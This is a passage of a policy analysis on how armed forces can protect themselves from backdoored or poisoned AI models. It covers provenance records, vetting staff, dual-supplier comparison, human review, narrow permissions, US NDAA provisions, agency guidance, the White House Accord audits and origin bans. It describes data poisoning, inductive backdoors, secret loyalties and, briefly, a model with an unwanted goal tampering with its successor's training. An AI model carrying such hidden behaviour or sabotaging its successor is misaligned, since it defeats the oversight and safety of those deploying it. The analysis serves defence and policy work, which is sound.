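| Security and screening at the developer | Intruders and many insiders | Poisoned web text, and executives who can override controls | Slower research and fewer possible recruits |
| A model trained by the government | The supplier's insiders | Poisoned web text and the government's own insiders | Money, and probably a weaker model |
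| A second supplier's model | A fault that only one model has | Faults that both took from the same source | Twice the computing, and time spent on disagreements |
| Checks by people | Errors a checker can see | Omissions, unless the checker reads the originals | Staff time |
| Few permissions | Direct damage by an agent | Misleading answers | A less useful tool |

### Records of where everything came from

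A provenance record lists the data, code and earlier models used to make a model, and who changed each of them. If every stage is signed, the record exposes a swapped file. Because it lists earlier models, it would also have shown a buyer that DeepSeek used R1's answers to train the Llama version that CrowdStrike tested.

A record of where training data came from can't show that the data was sound. An entry may correctly state that a document came from a well-known website, even though a stranger wrote the relevant paragraph. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "inductive backdoors", where the model learns both the trigger and the harmful response by generalising from examples that contain neither, so someone who read every listed document could still miss the backdoor.

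Training records are most valuable after someone discovers a compromise. If investigators learn that a data contractor was working for a foreign intelligence service, a supplier with good records can list the model versions that trained on the contractor's examples, and an army can withdraw them. Without records, every recent version is suspect. Banerjee and Aarne open with a similar fictional case, set in 2028, in which a developer finds out after nine months that its coding model has a backdoor. Companies and agencies then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. An army can prepare for this with little effort by recording which model version produced each program or report.

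Disclosing data sources burdens the supplier most. Developers treat these sources as trade secrets, and some face copyright suits over them, so they have good reasons to resist. Having a cleared inspector read the records at the supplier's premises would be a workable compromise.

### Screening the people, and the software, that train the model

Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. A developer could also require two people to approve any change to the training data. These measures guard against the attackers best placed to plant a complex behaviour, but not against poisoned web pages. They also slow research, and a rule that only cleared citizens may access the training system would exclude many of a developer's engineers.

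The legal deterrent against subverting a model is less certain when no foreign government is involved. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when one is. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has tested it on an employee who used authorized access to subvert a model.

Personnel screening also doesn't cover AI agents. Developers use their models to write code and want them to do more of the research, so a model with an unwanted goal might get the chance to tamper with its successor's training. A developer therefore has to restrict and log its agents' access, as it does for its engineers.

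A buyer can't easily tell whether any of this works. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which intelligence agencies would test developers' security and private companies would try to poison frontier models. A failed attempt would be some evidence of good security, and a successful one would show the developer what to fix.

### Training a model from scratch

A government that trains its own model no longer has to trust a supplier's staff. The computing for a modest model is affordable. Meta reported using about 1.5 million processor-hours to train the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which would cost about $3 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, took about 31 million hours, or about $62 million. These estimates exclude salaries, data and failed runs. But Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and today's leading models are far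 more capable and cost much more to train.

Training data is the harder problem. If the government trains on the public web, it takes in the same poisoned pages as everybody else. It could use only vetted text, but there is much less of that. Ten million books of about 100,000 tokens each contain 1 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3. The government would also have to screen its own engineers, who would have the same opportunities to tamper with the model as a company's engineers.

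This makes sense for a narrow job, such as sorting messages, where a small model performs well enough. For general analysis or programming, an army would have to accept a considerably weaker model to protect against a threat of unknown size.

### Why two suppliers may count as one

Running two companies' models on the same task can expose a fault that only one of them has. In the earlier example of a model that screens 10,000 reports a day, the backdoor hides 20 urgent reports. If a second, clean model of the same quality also screens the reports, it flags about 18 of the 20.

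Adding the second model would give staff almost twice as many reports to read if the two models make their mistakes independently. The first model normally flags about 580 reports, of which 90 are urgent. The second would flag about 475 that the first rejected, nearly all of them false alarms. The extra reading may be worthwhile for warnings of an attack, but hardly for supply requests.

The benefit also depends on the models having different faults, but models from different companies often share sources. Many developers train on the same web archives and buy training examples from the same contractors. Some start from the same open-weight model or train on another model's answers. Their models may also share weaknesses, as Tan and colleagues' results with attack prompts suggest.

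Let s be the chance that a shared source plants a fault in both models, and q the chance that each model separately acquires one. The chance that both are faulty is

P(both) = s + (1 − s)q²

With made-up values of 1% for s and 2% for q, each model has about a 3% chance of a fault, and the chance that both are faulty is 1.04%. Two models with the same 3% risk but no shared source would both be faulty only 0.09% of the time, so the shared source makes a double failure almost 12 times as likely. The real difference is larger because two separately planted backdoors would seldom respond to the same trigger, so comparing the models would usually still reveal a backdoor. The shared source accounts for most double failures whenever s is much larger than q².

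The number of contracts is therefore a poor measure of how independent an army's models are. Microsoft, for instance, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, so an army with contracts at both Microsoft and OpenAI could end up comparing a model with itself. Before relying on a comparison, a buyer should ask each supplier about its base model, its web data, its contractors and any model-written text it trained on.

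### Checks by people, and narrow permissions

To check a model's summary, a person has to compare it with the original reports. If a unit receives 1,000 summaries a day and staff check 5% of them at 15 minutes each, the work takes 12.5 hours, or most of two analysts' working days. A unit can limit this work by checking every summary that could lead to an attack and only a random sample of the rest.

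The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, that this does not mean manual control. A person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. If the assessment came from a compromised model, that person's judgment adds little protection. Officials can also waive the directive's review process in cases of urgent military need, although they must now notify Congress within 30 days.

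Limiting permissions is cheaper and more reliable, though it makes the model less convenient to use. An agent that can only read one folder and write to another can't delete backups stored elsewhere, whatever its weights contain. Permissions don't prevent slanted answers, so they are much more useful for a programming agent than for a model that summarizes intelligence. Software can also monitor a running model and block some harmful actions, though it misses others and raises false alarms.

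An army does not need anyone's consent to start with narrow permissions, checks against original documents and a log of model versions. The other measures need cooperation from suppliers, which rules can require.

### What Congress told the Pentagon to do

The defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Three of its sections cover the security or assessment of AI systems in general. All three bind the Pentagon, but Congress left the detailed requirements for the Pentagon to write.

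The broadest current requirement is a department-wide policy for AI cybersecurity. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put it into effect. Most of the threats the section lists, such as data leakage, jailbreaks and model extraction, come from people who reach the system or feed it inputs. But the section also lists model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and it calls for testing and auditing to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The policy should therefore address both access to a model and the soundness of the model itself. A report on the department's practices, including its use of models from foreign countries of concern, was due to the armed services committees by August 31, but the section does not require the Pentagon to publish it.

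Section 1513 could do more about inherited faults because it reaches suppliers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and theft. It also requires the Pentagon to impose the framework's practices on contractors by changing its acquisition rules or taking similar action. The technology it covers includes model weights, source code and the data used in development. The Pentagon could use these provisions to demand provenance records from every company that develops or hosts a model for it.

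Several features, however, limit how well the framework addresses inherited risk. The section names insider threats in the Pentagon's own workforce, but not in the developer's. The framework must be proportionate to the harm if a system is "stolen or tampered with", which leaves out unintentional faults. It must also build on existing rules, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which mainly checks whether contractors keep sensitive information confidential. A framework based on that scheme may well do more to prevent theft than to ensure that models are sound.

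Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework but required a status update in June 2026. It also told the secretary to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect speed to take priority, because Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Lawfare, the same strategy calls for approaching such trade-offs as if the country were at war.

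Section 1533 requires a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses, covering testing, security and documents about how developers built the models. A team has until June 2027 to design the assessment, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. An army that installs a new version every three months would go through eight versions between the act becoming law and the January 2028 deadline.

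The definition of a major system is a bigger problem. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, and that it is unclear how the department will assess the others. A model fine-tuned on one compartment's secrets might have 50 users, so it could fall outside the only provision that sets a date for assessing models, even though it would be among the hardest for outsiders to examine.

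The fiscal 2027 act was still unfinished on December 8, 2026, when the House and Senate released differing versions, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a pilot programme on automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. Such tools generally find where sensitive data is stored and who can access it, so the pilot mainly concerns access. Committee drafts from the summer also contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, which could help one unit warn the others about a faulty model.

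### Guidance from the Pentagon, the NSA, NIST and Britain

The Pentagon's chief information officer published an *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* in 2025. It gives nonbinding advice on how to apply the department's ordinary security approval process, which is mandatory, to AI systems. Approval mostly establishes that a system has the right protections around it.

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the National Security Agency (NSA) with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, comes closer to addressing the inherited risk. It recommends, but does not require, tracking where data comes from, verifying it with checksums and signing approved changes. It also warns about poisoned data, including attacks in which someone buys lapsed web addresses. Most of the advice is for whoever holds the training data, so a military buyer can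 follow it for fine-tuning but has to ask the supplier about the data used in earlier training.

In August 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate sets for organisations that use generative AI, those that run agents, and developers. Companies don't have to follow NIST's publications unless a law or contract requires it. Section 1513 may lead to such contracts, since it directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's security series as far as feasible. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks for protecting models throughout development, and the proposed controls for developers would be the obvious place to start.

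Britain's Ministry of Defence has a more general directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, issued in November 2024. It binds the ministry's own staff and covers safety, security and testing over a system's whole life, so it addresses soundness as well as access. Suppliers have to comply only as far as their contracts require. Britain also has a voluntary code of practice for AI security, published in January 2025, under which developers should document their training data and release checksums for their models.

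A rule can require an army to test for tampering, but nobody has a reliable test. Where these documents address soundness, they therefore mostly prescribe records, reviews and general duties.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports. The Accord creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

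The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Accord doesn't clearly require these audits to look for hidden behaviours. The risks Mascellino lists from its text are misalignment, cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. Backdoors, poisoned data and secret loyalties are not on the list. An auditor could reasonably treat a secret loyalty as a failure of alignment and look for one. But the auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work, and a company with good controls can still ship a model with an undetected backdoor.

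The scope of each audit depends largely on the company and the auditor it hires. The Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the criticism is fair. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different depth. Even a rigorous auditor has a technical problem, because frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

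OpenAI took a fairly encouraging first step on November 16, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, and presented them as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that claim plausible and praised the choice of partners, but considered the arrangement weaker than chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Access matters a great deal because questioning a model is the weakest way to find a hidden behaviour.

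Of the seven companies that the Associated Press listed in the Pentagon's May agreements for classified networks, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord, but Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection did not. An audit at the developer also can't cover changes that a military unit makes later by fine-tuning the model.

| Rule | Binding? | Access to the system | Soundness of the model |
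|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | On the Pentagon | Yes | Partly: tampering and supply-chain attacks |
| Section 1513 | On the Pentagon, then on contractors through its rules | Yes | Partly: poisoning and tampering |
| Section 1533 | On the Pentagon | Yes | Possibly, through tests and development documents |
| Pentagon tailoring guide | Advice on a mandatory process | Yes | Partly |
| NSA and partners' data guidance | No | Yes | Partly: the training data |
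| NIST's planned controls | Only through a law or contract | Yes | Partly |
| Britain's JSP 936 | On the ministry | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| White House Accord | No | Partly | Possibly, as part of alignment |

### Does a supplier's nationality predict a sound model?

Congress has also taken the much simpler approach of banning suppliers by origin. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, within 30 days, and it bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. The act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The law firm Freshfields places the ban in a series that includes the 2019 NDAA's prohibition on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

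The mandatory ban is narrow. For other AI companies based in China and a few other countries, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, the secretary only had to consider issuing guidance. The secretary can also waive the ban for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions". The testing exception is sensible because people need to run foreign models to study them.

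Supporters of origin-based bans have a reasonable argument. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so Beijing could order a developer to plant a backdoor without infiltrating the company. If tests can't rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to judge partly by who had the motive and opportunity to plant one. A ban is also easy to apply and needs no technical evidence about any particular model. CrowdStrike's findings about R1's code give the argument some support, whatever their cause.

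Critics can answer that the most likely foreign attacks don't require a foreign supplier. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case, Chinese agents poison an American company's model through stolen accounts and public code. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a telecommunications company often services its equipment after the sale and may keep a connection to it, while the maker of a downloaded model has no access to a copy behind an air gap. Only the inherited risk remains there, and every developer's models carry some of it. A Chinese open-weight model is also easier to inspect than an American model that the buyer can use only through a vendor's service.

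A hypothetical calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose an army is considering ten models. One comes from a rival state and has a 5% chance of containing a serious backdoor, and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The expected number of backdoored models is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. Banning the rival's model removes the largest single risk but only about 36% of the total. The remaining 64% comes from the other nine models, which officials may examine less closely because they passed the test of origin.

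A model's origin can therefore justify rejecting it for sensitive work, but is a poor reason to trust it. Origin also gets harder to establish as developers build on one another's models. The ban covers the Llama version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. But if an American start-up trained its own model on the same answers, it is far from clear that the result would count as AI "developed by" DeepSeek, although it could inherit the same faults. Requiring developers to disclose every base model and model-written dataset they used would deal with that case, and the Pentagon could write such a requirement into its contracts under section 1513.
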